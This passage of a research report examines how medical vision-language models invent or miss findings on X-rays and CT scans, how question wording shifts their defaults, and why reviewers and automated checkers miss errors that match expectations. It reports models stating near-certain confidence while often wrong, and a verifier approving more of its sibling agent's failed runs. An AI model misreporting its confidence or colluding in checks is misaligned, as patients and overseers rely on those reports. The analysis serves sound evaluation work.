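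The models most often invented lung opacity (29.6%), pleural effusion (28.2%) and an enlarged heart (24.1%), which were also the three most common findings in the sample. They missed an enlarged central chest outline (79.8%) and fractures (75.0%) even more often than pneumothorax (71.2%). Only 18 of the images had a confirmed fracture, so a few wrong labels could change the fracture miss rate a lot. The labels leave out anything radiologists didn't report, so a model that correctly reported an unmentioned effusion would be counted as having invented it.

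The 153 normal X-rays had no findings to miss, so every error of this kind on them was a fabrication. Gemini 3 Flash invented a finding in 89.1% of its responses to these images, GPT-5.1 in 54.0% and BiomedCLIP in 7.6%. Wang and Li rated 51.9% of the errors on normal images as severe, compared with 27.4% to 43.8% on abnormal ones. The difference is partly a matter of definition, because their example of a severe error is a pneumothorax invented on a normal image. Averaged over the six models, however, a smaller share of responses contained a severe error for normal images (58%) than for images with exactly one abnormality (65%).

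The models were also asked in every request to state their confidence from 0 to 100%. Qwen2-VL gave 100% in 89% of its responses, and 73.6% of those contained an error. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.725 for Qwen2-VL, 0.411 for GPT-5.1 and 0.113 for Gemini 3 Flash. Although Gemini's gap was small, 71.2% of its responses contained an error.

### How the question sets the default

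The same models made very different numbers of errors on the same images when the request changed. The table shows the share of responses with at least one error.

| Model | Describe all findings | Yes or no to one finding | Differential diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 79.1% | 27.6% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.7% | 20.8% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.9% | 29.8% | 96.5% |
| InternVL2 | 97.2% | 33.9% | 98.6% |
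| LLaVA-NeXT | 81.7% | 20.9% | 98.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 83.2% | 65.0% | 98.8% |

Requests for a differential diagnosis produced the most fabrications, 8,375 of the 22,560. A healthy patient's X-ray shows nothing to put on such a list, but the model is still asked for one. The method may overstate the problem, because a disease that a model mentions only as a possibility can count as an invented finding. Responses with errors were also longer, averaging 1,297 characters compared with 402 for those without, and a longer response has more room for mistakes.

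The low error rates on yes-or-no questions are misleading. The right answer was "yes" for 79% of them, so a model that always answered "yes" would be wrong only 21% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT had almost exactly that error rate because they nearly always answered "yes". Their balanced accuracy was 52.7% and 50.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Qwen2-VL usually answered "no", with a sensitivity of 20.8% and a specificity of 88.8%. GPT-5.1 made more errors than Gemini but was much better at distinguishing "yes" cases from "no" cases, with a balanced accuracy of 74.2%.

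The request may change the model's prior, which would explain these defaults. A model trained to write hospital reports has a prior toward normal findings. People usually ask for a differential diagnosis when something is wrong, which fits the disease-heavy mirages that Asadi and colleagues found. A question that names a finding can also raise the prior that the finding is present. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, argues that such questions in the training data are mostly about findings that are present.

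Suppose a faint shadow is four times as likely in patients with an effusion as in patients without one. If a model writing a report starts from a 5% probability of effusion, the shadow raises it to 17%, and the model writes "no effusion". If a question about effusion makes the starting probability 60%, the same shadow raises it to 86%, and the model answers "yes", even though it extracts the same evidence from the image.

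Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, gave HuatuoGPT-Vision, an open medical model, the same X-rays with differently worded requests. For each of seven findings, they used 432 X-rays that showed it and 432 that didn't. When the model could explain its answer, it found 0.2% of nodules and 0.7% of effusions. When it had to answer in one word, it found 79.2% and 69.4%. False alarms rose by about as much, so the one-word request made the model report findings more often without making it better at recognizing disease.

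Small changes in a question's wording can also change a model's answers. In *ModaLens* (2026), replacing "Does this chest X-ray show [finding]?" with "Is [finding] present on this chest X-ray?" raised a model's specificity from 0.06 to 0.29. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), rewording changed 5 to 22% of the models' answers about how suspicious a mammogram looked and 3 to 38% of their answers about breast density. Accuracy changed by at most 5.4 percentage points because most changes were from one wrong answer to another.

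Rewording the question does not always change a model's default answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the general model on which HuatuoGPT-Vision is based, answered "no" for all 432 X-rays with a pneumothorax, whichever of four wordings was used.

### Five report generators in an emergency department

Lingshu found 67% of the pneumothoraces in Kale and Bajwa's test when asked directly, but mentioned none of the nine when it wrote reports for the emergency patients in Seoul. If it had a 67% chance of reporting each one, the chance of missing all nine would be about 1 in 22,000. The task may not explain the whole difference, though, because the two tests used different patients, and many of the X-rays in the first showed a chest drain, which could have revealed the diagnosis.

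In the Seoul study, Lim and colleagues compared reports from the five generators with those radiologists wrote during normal work. They checked both against same-day CT scans, which show much more than X-rays. For each finding, the table gives the share of affected patients whose report mentioned it.

| Finding (patients) | Radiologists | AIRead | MedGemma | MAIRA-2 | MedVersa | Lingshu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
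| Lung opacity (257) | 60.7% | 77.8% | 76.7% | 51.4% | 39.3% | 16.3% |
| Pleural effusion (202) | 43.1% | 68.3% | 71.8% | 43.6% | 48.0% | 21.3% |
| Nodule or mass (112) | 20.5% | 36.6% | 26.8% | 7.1% | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| Emphysema (84) | 6.0% | 15.5% | 4.8% | 6.0% | 20.2% | 2.4% |
| Enlarged heart (75) | 21.3% | 86.7% | 73.3% | 72.0% | 69.3% | 86.7% |
| Pneumothorax (9) | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

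The same model can default to reporting disease for one finding and no disease for another. Lingshu reported an enlarged heart in 86.7% of the patients who had one and in 38.5% of those who did not, yet it mentioned only one of the 112 nodules and masses.

Three chest radiologists also rated all the reports without knowing who or what had written them. They found an unacceptable and clinically significant miss in 5.3% of ratings for AIRead, a commercial Korean model, and in 13.9% for the original reports. The other models' rates ranged from 16.8% for MedGemma to 43.0% for Lingshu.

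The study probably makes the radiologists look worse than they are. Their reports had a median length of five words, so they may have seen some enlarged hearts and decided they weren't worth mentioning. A national strike by trainee doctors had increased the workload of the senior radiologists. Some findings are barely visible on an X-ray, and neither the radiologists nor any model reported the ten cases of miliary nodules, which are tiny spots scattered through the lungs. Two of the study's senior authors hold shares in AIRead's maker, although they had no part in managing or analyzing the data.

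A higher sensitivity can come from recognizing disease better or simply from reporting it more readily. Signal detection theory separates the two. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) gives the formulas:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*H* is the share of real cases reported, *F* is the share of false alarms among the other cases, and *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and 0 means none. A positive *c* means a leaning towards "no". Applying the formulas to the figures for pleural effusion gives:

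| Report source | Sensitivity | Specificity | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRead | 68.3% | 92.0% | 1.88 | 0.47 |
| MedVersa | 48.0% | 97.1% | 1.85 | 0.97 |
| Radiologists | 43.1% | 97.5% | 1.78 | 1.06 |
| MedGemma | 71.8% | 75.0% | 1.25 | 0.05 |
| MAIRA-2 | 43.6% | 91.3% | 1.20 | 0.76 |
| Lingshu | 21.3% | 90.2% | 0.50 | 1.05 |

AIRead, MedVersa and the radiologists distinguished patients with and without an effusion about equally well. AIRead found more effusions mostly because it reported them on weaker evidence. MedGemma had the highest sensitivity but discriminated less well than those three. Lingshu's bias towards "no" was about as strong as the radiologists', and its low sensitivity came from poor discrimination. The formulas assume the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for patients with an effusion and one for those without, so small differences between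 the values mean little.

### Unexpected pneumothorax at Northwestern

A hospital needs to know how a report generator performs on a stream of ordinary patients, where urgent findings are very rare. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that drafted reports on X-rays of all parts of the body at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system in and around Chicago. From February to April 2024, a second program searched the drafts in real time for unexpected pneumothoraces that needed urgent attention, but it did not show its alerts to doctors.

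Among 97,651 X-ray studies, 33 showed such a pneumothorax and had led a radiologist to notify the patient's doctors. The system flagged 24 of them, for a sensitivity of 72.7%, and its specificity was 99.9%. With only 33 cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be between about 56% and 85%. The count relies on the radiologists' final reports, so it leaves out any pneumothorax that both the radiologist and the model missed.

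The system raised 78 flags. Of these, 56 marked real pneumothoraxes, but only 24 met the full criteria. Only about one study in 3,000 had a qualifying case, so a flag would need a likelihood ratio of about 3,000 to make such a case more likely than not. The flags had a ratio of about 1,300, which is strong evidence, but the odds that a flagged case qualified were still only 24 to 54.

In all nine missed cases, the model's draft reported no significant pneumothorax. The radiologists had described eight of the nine as "small", "suspected" or "uncertain". Either a strong expectation of a normal lung or weak visual evidence could lead to that sentence, so these cases cannot show which caused the misses.

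### Newer models and other kinds of scan

More training data has narrowed the gap between specialized models and radiologists, though less so for omissions. Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*, trained a model called MAIRA-X on 3.1 million chest X-ray studies from the Mayo Clinic. Nine radiologists then reviewed original and generated reports on 600 studies without knowing which was which. They found critical errors in 4.6% of the generated reports and 3.0% of the originals, and wrongly worded sentences in 12.3% and 11.0%. Omissions differed more, appearing in 12.7% of the generated reports and 8.0% of the originals. The test patients came from the same health system as the training data, so the gap may be wider elsewhere.

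One remedy is to include rare findings more often in a model's training data. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov et al., 2026) describes how the company Harrison.ai oversampled rare findings and difficult cases so that its model would not favor common ones. For the previous version, the report cites a hallucination rate of 5.7% from an outside study, compared with 10.8% for Gemini 2.5 and 19.3% for MAIRA-2. These figures do not show whether oversampling reduced omissions.

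CT scans are harder for these models than X-rays, because one scan contains many images and the reports are longer. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to count clinically significant errors, both missed and invented findings, in reports from 13 CT models on four collections of chest and abdominal scans. It compared each model with a fixed normal report, an image-blind baseline like those described earlier. In 38 of 41 tests, the model made significantly more errors than the fixed report, by up to 3.2 per scan. The models never reported more than 38% of the significant findings, and they added 0.4 to 3.2 unsupported ones per report. Chest X-ray models did better, but they beat the fixed report in only 6 of 30 tests.

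Models reported some CT findings almost regardless of what the scan showed. CT-CHAT reported atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue) in 57% of the scans whose original report mentioned it and in 49% of those whose report did not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so a mention of atelectasis by CT-CHAT is almost no evidence that the patient has it. The newer NV-Reason-CT reported it in 47% and 11% of these scans, a ratio of about 4.3. Merlin, a model for abdominal scans, reported a hysterectomy (removal of the uterus) in 84% of all scans and in 86% of those whose original report described a prostate.

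The error counts depend on a language model's judgment of what is significant. Radiologists who checked a sample agreed with 93.6% of the errors it counted but gave a lower severity rating to a quarter of those it had called significant. Some findings counted as invented may also be real ones that a radiologist left out of the report. For two of the collections, however, Corbière and colleagues calculated that 43 to 69% of the invented findings would have to be excusable for even the most favorable result to match the fixed normal report.

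The newest general models still miss findings and invent them. *Trick-or-Treat* (2026) tested three of them on two groups of 40 clinical photographs. In the group with more serious abnormalities, Claude Fable 5.1 missed findings on 27.5% of the photographs, GPT-6 Astra on 10% and Gemini 4 Argon on 7.5%. In the other group, which mostly showed normal or harmless features, GPT-6 Astra invented findings on 37.5%, Gemini 4 Argon on 35% and Claude Fable 5.1 on 25%. Claude missed the most and invented the least, which could reflect a higher threshold for reporting disease. In a group of 40, the difference between 35% and 37.5% is one photograph.

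Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven leading systems 32 difficult cases from real practice. Systems from different companies missed the same findings and tended to stop after the first abnormality in an image. The systems may have missed the same findings because they learned the same expectations from similar data, or because those findings are hard to see.

### Weak vision or strong expectations

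A model may miss a pneumothorax because its image encoder barely registers the thin line at the edge of the lung. Its prior may then determine the answer only because the encoder provides so little evidence. This rival explanation predicts many of the same errors as the one based on expectations, and both can have the same cause, since a model that has seen few pneumothoraces in training will expect them less and also be worse at recognizing them.

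Models also misreport unusual anatomy that is easy to see, so faint lesions can't explain all their errors. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on 100 images of rare but plainly visible variations and 100 matching images of typical anatomy, across seven kinds of imaging. Average accuracy was 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on the rare variants. GPT-5, the best model on the variants, scored 44%, while three medical students averaged 83%. For patients whose two kidneys had fused into one, the models reported two separate kidneys 96% of the time. Telling the models that rare variants were possible raised most scores in that test by only 4 to 14 points.

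These errors clearly follow expectations. But a model that cannot trace a kidney's outline would also answer "two", so the test does not show whether the model detected the fused kidney but answered "two" anyway.

Gurram kept the question fixed and removed the evidence. Software erased the lesion from colonoscopy pictures, X-rays, ultrasounds and other scans by filling the area with matching tissue. As a control, the same software filled an area of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion alone. Nine leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, detected 83 to 89% of the real lesions. They also reported 41 to 62% of the erased ones. The main score was

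P(absent or refer | lesion erased) − P(absent or refer | control edit)

where "refer" means passing the case to a doctor. A model that ignores the lesion scores 0. The nine models scored 0.27 to 0.47, so the lesion influenced their answers but much less than it should have.

Some erasures may have been incomplete. Two trainee physicians who did not know which images Gurram had edited still reported a finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images. Judging by their readings, the erasures worked best in colonoscopy, where the leading models still reported 45% of the erased polyps.

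Gurram also trained a small open model on such edited images, after which it reported only 1% of the erased polyps. The model's internal activations had separated erased from intact lesions nearly as well before this training, so training seems mainly to have taught it to use information it already had. After training, the activations held hardly any more information than the answers did, so the model probably missed the remaining lesions because its visual processing did not pick them up.

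The same model at first found none of 48 pneumothoraces from another hospital collection. Gurram traced this to the first stage of training, which had included only four images with a pneumothorax. After retraining on more patients with the condition, the model found 53 of 100 pneumothoraces in new patients. This is good evidence that rarity in training causes misses, but it doesn't show whether the model missed them because it didn't expect them or because it couldn't recognize them, since more examples improve both.

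To tell weak vision from an expectation that overrides the image, researchers need lesions whose presence is certain, a range of lesion sizes, and access to the model's activations. Kale and Bajwa came close to this with 432 X-rays on which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax. If the model's vision is weak, it should find larger lesions more easily, and a simple classifier should fail to detect lesions from its activations. If an expectation overrides the image, the classifier should detect them even when the model answers "no".

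Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision missed all 432 pneumothoraces, including the 144 largest, while Lingshu found 83% of those 144. Sharper images did not help. A version of Qwen2.5-VL about ten times larger, tested on the earlier X-rays, found only 19 of 432. Yet a classifier could detect pneumothorax from the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B (AUC 0.716) and HuatuoGPT-Vision (AUC 0.746). As with the blue banana, the models contained information that their answers did not reflect.

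But the failing models also had weaker information. Lingshu, which is built on the same Qwen model, had an AUC of 0.851. Under the bell-curve assumption, a reader that used Qwen's activations perfectly, with 5% false alarms, would find about 20% of the pneumothoraces, compared with about 43% for Lingshu. Correcting Qwen's leaning towards "no" would therefore recover some of the missed cases but leave most undetected.

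For some findings, models seem to make errors only because their vision is weak. *MedProb* (2026) describes questions that both the model and a classifier applied to its activations got wrong, such as whether a brain lesion has a bright ring around it on an MRI scan. Changing the wording or the threshold cannot help with these questions.

Outside researchers cannot inspect the activations of closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, but they can separately vary the size of a verified lesion and the wording of the question. They can then check whether the model finds more lesions without raising more false alarms.

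## Why an error that fits expectations gives a reviewer no warning

A radiologist can correct a draft that misses a collapsed lung, and an office worker can check whether an agent saved a file, but first they have to suspect that something is wrong. Merlin, the abdominal CT model described earlier, reported a hysterectomy in 86% of the scans whose original report described a prostate. A radiologist who reads that a man has had his uterus removed will look at the scan again. If a draft says "No pneumothorax" when the patient has a collapsed lung, the radiologist has no such reason for suspicion, because the same sentence appears in so many correct reports. This is an *expectation-matching error*, an error whose content is what a reviewer would have expected to read.

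### When a second look seems worthwhile

Checking a sentence against the image takes time, so it is worth doing when

chance that the sentence is wrong × harm of leaving it wrong > cost of checking

Suppose a check takes one minute and always reveals the error, and the reviewer considers an uncorrected error as bad as 100 lost minutes. Then checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 1%.

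Take a group of patients in which 2% have a collapsed lung, and a generator that writes "no pneumothorax" for 99% of the healthy patients and 80% of the others. For a patient whose draft contains the sentence, the odds of a collapsed lung are

20/980 × 0.80/0.99 ≈ 0.016

or about 1.6%. The sentence has barely lowered the risk, and the reviewer should check the image. Now suppose the reviewer wrongly believes that the generator overlooks only 10% of collapsed lungs. By the same formula, the risk seems to be 0.2%, and checking seems a waste of time. The reviewer's reasoning is sound, but they have overestimated how much the sentence depends on the image.

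An omission is harder to catch than an invented finding because the draft contains no sentence about it. A reviewer who checks each line of the draft against the image won't be led to a nodule that the draft never mentions. To find it, they have to read the image as if there were no draft, which takes up much of the time the draft was meant to save. A false "no pneumothorax" is a worse error than silence, but it gives the reviewer something to check. An obstacle left out of an agent's final message, such as a missing file, is hard to catch for the same reason.

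### What review leaves behind

Suppose 5% of a system's outputs are wrong. (For comparison, Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, put the diagnostic error rate of practicing radiologists at 3 to 6%.) Suppose also that a reviewer catches 80% of odd errors but only 30% of expected ones. These catch rates are invented for illustration. The share of outputs that stay wrong after review is

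odd errors: 0.05 × (1 − 0.80) = 1.0%

expected errors: 0.05 × (1 − 0.30) = 3.5%

Real systems make both kinds. The table shows 2,000 outputs with 100 errors, half of each kind.

| | Odd errors | Expected errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Caught | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Left after review | 10 | 35 | 45 |

Expected errors are half of all errors before review and 78% of those that remain afterward. Counting only the errors the reviewer corrects gives an error rate of 2.75% instead of 5%, and makes odd errors look more common because they are 73% of the corrections. A developer who relied on these corrections might remove every odd error and leave the expected ones. The system would then make half as many errors, but the number left after review would fall only from 45 to 35.

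### Fifty drafts without an error

If 2% of outputs are wrong, the chance that a reviewer meets no error in 50 outputs is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

or 36%. A reviewer who catches only 30% of the errors will notice one in just 0.6% of outputs, and the chance of noticing none in 50 rises to 74%. After such a run, most people would check the next draft less carefully.

When errors are easy to miss, a run of outputs that all look correct is weak evidence that the system is reliable. Suppose the reviewer is unsure whether the error rate is 2% or 0.2%. If they notice every error, they are about 2.5 times as likely to find none in 50 outputs at the lower rate as at the higher one. If they notice 30% of errors, they are only about 1.3 times as likely.

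Radiologists use the term "satisfaction of report" for accepting an earlier report without reassessing the image. Conti and colleagues list AI's influence on this habit as a hypothesis. The next section describes experiments that test a closely related tendency by giving clinicians wrong AI advice.

Rare errors are still better than frequent ones. If a system is wrong 5% of the time and a reviewer catches 30% of its errors, 3.5% of its outputs are still wrong. That is more than the 2% left by a system that is wrong 2% of the time and gets no review.

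### People miss rare targets

An error that occurs once in 50 drafts is a rare target, and people miss rare targets more often than common ones. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched for targets in pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of them when half of the pictures contained a target and 30% when only 1% did.

Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff challenged the usual reading of this result in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. Their 20 volunteers looked for a tool among photographs of other objects. Those who could not change an answer missed 10% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one and 31% when 2% did. Those who could press a key to reverse their previous answer missed only 10% when 2% of the pictures contained one. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often noticed the rare tool but had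 answered "absent" too quickly. They doubted that the effect explained misses in radiology, where readers typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, whereas their volunteers took less than three seconds per picture.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a similar pattern in a hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with a visible cancer and 50 normal ones to the routine screening work of 14 radiologists. About 1% of the mammograms in that work showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session, where half of the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

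Besides the difference in frequency, the radiologists in the later session knew that they were in a study. Evans and colleagues explain the effect mainly by a stricter threshold for reporting an ambiguous shadow and a tendency to stop searching sooner. False alarms fell from 27% in the session to 20% in the clinic, though that difference could be due to chance. By the bell-curve formulas in the previous section, a threshold change that produced this drop would raise misses from 12% to only about 17%. Shorter searches or other differences between the clinic and the study probably account for some of the remaining rise in misses, but a false-alarm rate based on 50 normal cases is imprecise.

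Extremely rare targets may be even harder to spot. Players of an airport-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A specific kind of error can be that rare even if errors in general are not. The unexpected, urgent pneumothoraces at Northwestern, for example, made up about 0.03% of the X-ray studies.

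Boredom may be a large part of why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search online for a T among L shapes and asked after a quarter of the trials whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering explained most of the difference in misses between rare and common targets. A reviewer who reads one correct, nearly identical draft after another seems likely to lose focus in the same way, but searching for letters is very different from reading X-rays.

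The low-prevalence effect is also hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, such as forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer helped, and they also raised false alarms. Rarity can also have the opposite effect, leading people to widen what they count as a target. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) examines the role of feedback in both effects.

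### The gorilla in the lung scan

Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in lung CT scans and inserted a picture of a gorilla into a few of the slices. Only four radiologists noticed it, and none of the novices did (*The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, 2023). Psychologists use the term *inattentional blindness* for failing to notice a fully visible but unexpected object while concentrating on something else. Although the radiologists did better than the novices here, the 2023 paper argues that expertise can also make the effect worse.

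The gorilla experiment is often cited to explain missed diagnoses, but Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, reviewed 14 papers and found that most did not clearly show that inattentional blindness caused the errors. By their definition, the object must be entirely unexpected, and the person must be able to do the assigned task without noticing it. The gorilla meets both conditions, but a pneumothorax usually does not, because a radiologist reading a chest X-ray knows that one may appear. Someone who reviews drafts also knows that errors may appear, so the rare-target experiments are closer to their situation.

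The gorilla study is still relevant to how reviewers divide their attention, because people tend to find what they are looking for. Hults and colleagues describe a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 patients. Two others, told to look for that type of lesion, found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients. A draft can similarly direct a reviewer's attention towards the findings it mentions and away from the rest of the image. The review suggests an additional reading by someone with different expectations or a different task, who might be looking for the finding the first reader did not expect.

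### Confidence and reasoning from the same expectation

Some systems give a confidence score or written reasoning with their output. These help a reviewer only if a different image would have produced a different score or different reasoning.

In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung. A model that writes "no pneumothorax, 98% confident" for every patient is perfectly calibrated, because it is right 98% of the time. But since every image gets the same score, a reviewer with time to check 65 images would have to choose them at random, and would find only one or two of the collapsed lungs. If the model's confidence depended on the shadow, it would be about 75% for the 65 patients with the shadow and 99.6% for the others. Checking the 65 low-confidence images would find 16 of the 20 collapsed lungs. Qwen2-VL stated 100% confidence in 89% of its responses, which makes it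 much closer to the first model than to the second.

Written reasoning can be just as uninformative. After "no pneumothorax", a model may add that the lung markings reach the chest wall on both sides, because that is a usual justification. If it would have written this for any image, the explanation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not reassure anyone. Details can also be invented. The models in the mirage study described tissue types and crowd sizes in images they never received. But a specific explanation shows the reviewer where to look, and it becomes useful evidence once they have looked there.

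### Proofreaders that read only the text

Automatic checkers face the same problem. A consistent checker that receives only the report will give the same verdict on two identical reports, even if one patient has a collapsed lung and the other does not. The fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B described earlier produced about six distinct reports for 2,000 patients, so such a checker could give those patients at most about six different verdicts.

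Text-only checkers are nevertheless good at finding wording errors. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Alibaba's Qwen3 on 95,582 real reports from a hospital in Kunming, China. Senior radiologists had found at least one error in 4.6% of them, such as "left" for "right" or "5 cm" for "5 mm". Qwen3 flagged 99% of the reports with errors, and 90% of the reports it flagged had one. On 300 of the faulty reports, it found and correctly classified 96% of the errors, taking about six seconds per report. Three radiologists found and correctly classified 45 to 67%, taking about a minute per report.

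These figures cover only errors visible in the text. An "omission" in the study is a finding that appears in the detailed description but not in the summary, or the reverse. A nodule missing from both does not count, and the senior radiologists who decided the correct answers did not see the images either. A report that described a collapsed lung as normal by default would pass, because all its sentences would agree with one another.

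The radiologists also gave Qwen3's explanations of the errors an average rating of 4.57 out of 5. Since most of its alarms were correct, the ratings show that the explanations were clear and plausible, but not that they could help a radiologist recognize a false alarm.

### Seeded errors

Researchers often test proofreaders by inserting errors into correct reports. In an early test at University Hospital of Cologne, researchers put 150 errors into 100 of 200 radiology reports. The errors included spelling mistakes, left-right mix-ups, and missing or added text. GPT-4 found 82.7% of them, while senior radiologists averaged 89.3% and less experienced ones 80.0%, according to RSNA's *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024).

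Newer models did worse on a different set of errors. Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, made four faulty versions of each of 256 reports and asked the models whether each version contained an error. GPT-4.1 answered correctly for 66.5% of the 1,024 versions and Llama 3.3 for 54.0%. The rates for GPT-4.1 varied greatly with the type of error:

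| Type of error | CT | MRI | X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong anatomical location | 81.7% | 49.0% | 79.2% |
| Physically impossible finding | 46.2% | 33.7% | 47.9% |
| Contradictory diagnosis | 88.5% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| Inappropriate recommendation | 72.1% | 79.8% | 85.4% |

One of the impossible findings was "metal calcifications" in the brain, which any radiologist would recognize as absurd. A model that relies on how reports normally sound may miss the error, because the phrase is grammatical and appears among the usual words about brain calcifications. Whether an error seems odd therefore depends on what the checker knows. A person and a program can usefully check the same report if they miss different errors.

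The two studies used different errors, reports and prompts, so they don't show that GPT-4.1 is a worse proofreader than GPT-4. The 2026 test contained no unaltered reports, so it could not measure false alarms, and a model that always answered "error" would have scored 100%. Both of its models are well behind current ones, and Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues gave them no examples and did not tune the prompt.

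Neither study tested whether the reports matched the images. Inserted errors also tend to leave traces in the text, which makes them easier to find than the errors a report generator makes on its own. In an early version of their test, Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026, *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*) found that a checker could score well on inserted errors by reading only the report.

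### Giving the checker evidence from the image

To avoid this problem, Cheng and colleagues designed a test that requires both the report and the image evidence. In their checker, RAD-LINTER, an image classifier scores an X-ray for nine findings. A small language model then compares the scores with the report and flags any disagreement, such as a high score for fluid around the lung and a statement in the report that there is none.

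Each test group combines two reports with two sets of scores. Suppose report A denies a finding and report B affirms it, and the score for that finding is high in one set and low in the other. Report A is then consistent only with the low score, and report B only with the high one. A checker that reads only the reports has to give each report the same verdict with both sets of scores, so it is right exactly half the time. A checker that reads only the scores is also right exactly half the time.

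On 131 such groups, RAD-LINTER judged 98.5% of the pairs correctly, compared with 80.5% for a program that searched for keywords and negations. On a second set, which included reports with more ambiguous wording, RAD-LINTER scored 93.4% and the keyword program 75.3%. The keyword program did as well as RAD-LINTER when a high score was paired with a report that denied or omitted the finding (98.2% against 97.4%). So for the errors that matter most here, the benefit comes from having image evidence at all, and the language model helps mainly with hedged or complicated wording.

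The test measures whether the checker compares a report with the scores correctly, not whether the scores are right. The test's answer key came from automatic labels, it paired reports with other patients' scores, and its main set included no pneumothorax (collapsed lung). In use, the checker can be no better than its classifier. If the classifier detected only the shadow from the earlier example, a checker that compared its scores flawlessly with 1,000 reports written as normal by default would still miss four collapsed lungs and raise 49 false flags.

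### When the system and its checker make the same mistake

The share of outputs that stay wrong after an automatic check is

chance that the system errs × chance that the checker misses *that* error

The share of outputs that stay wrong after checking equals the system's error rate times the checker's average miss rate only if the two make mistakes independently. Suppose a system errs 5% of the time and its checker misses 20% of the errors in a standard test. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of outputs stay wrong. If the checker shares the system's expectations and misses 70% of the system's errors, 3.5% stay wrong, the same share as with the human reviewer who caught 30% of expected errors.

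Agreement between a generator and a checker is also weaker evidence when both rely on the same sign. Suppose the generator reports a collapsed lung whenever it detects the shadow, and 4 of the 935 patients it reports as clear (0.43%) have a collapsed lung. A checker that relies on the same shadow will agree in all 935 cases, so the risk for each patient stays at 0.43%. An equally accurate checker that used independent evidence would catch about three of the four, and the risk for a patient whom both reported as clear would be about 0.09%.

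A checker from another company can still make the same errors as the system it checks. In *ClinEdge*, described earlier, systems from different companies missed the same findings. A classifier trained on labels from hospital reports can also learn to overlook the findings that radiologists tend to leave out. Shared errors may also explain why the Claude verifier approved more of the Claude agent's failed runs than of another agent's.

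Developers can measure the overlap by testing a checker on the generator's own mistakes, using cases where stronger evidence, such as the same-day CT scans in the Seoul study, has settled the answer. Hospitals could test human reviewers similarly. Evans and colleagues suggest slipping cases with known answers into routine work as a regular audit. An audit of people who review AI drafts would have to include drafts with ordinary-sounding errors, because a test with only odd errors would overestimate how many mistakes they catch.

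## What clinicians do with wrong AI readings and drafts

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence they could see themselves. Researchers measure it by giving clinicians AI output that contains known errors. Most experiments use wrong marks or scores on images. Fewer use written drafts or an AI that wrongly reports no abnormality, although both are closer to a draft reading "no pneumothorax" for an image that shows a collapsed lung.

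### Wrong scores on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the system was simulated. All ten suggestions in a practice set were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 suggestions wrong.

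| Radiologists | Right category when the suggestion was right | Right category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

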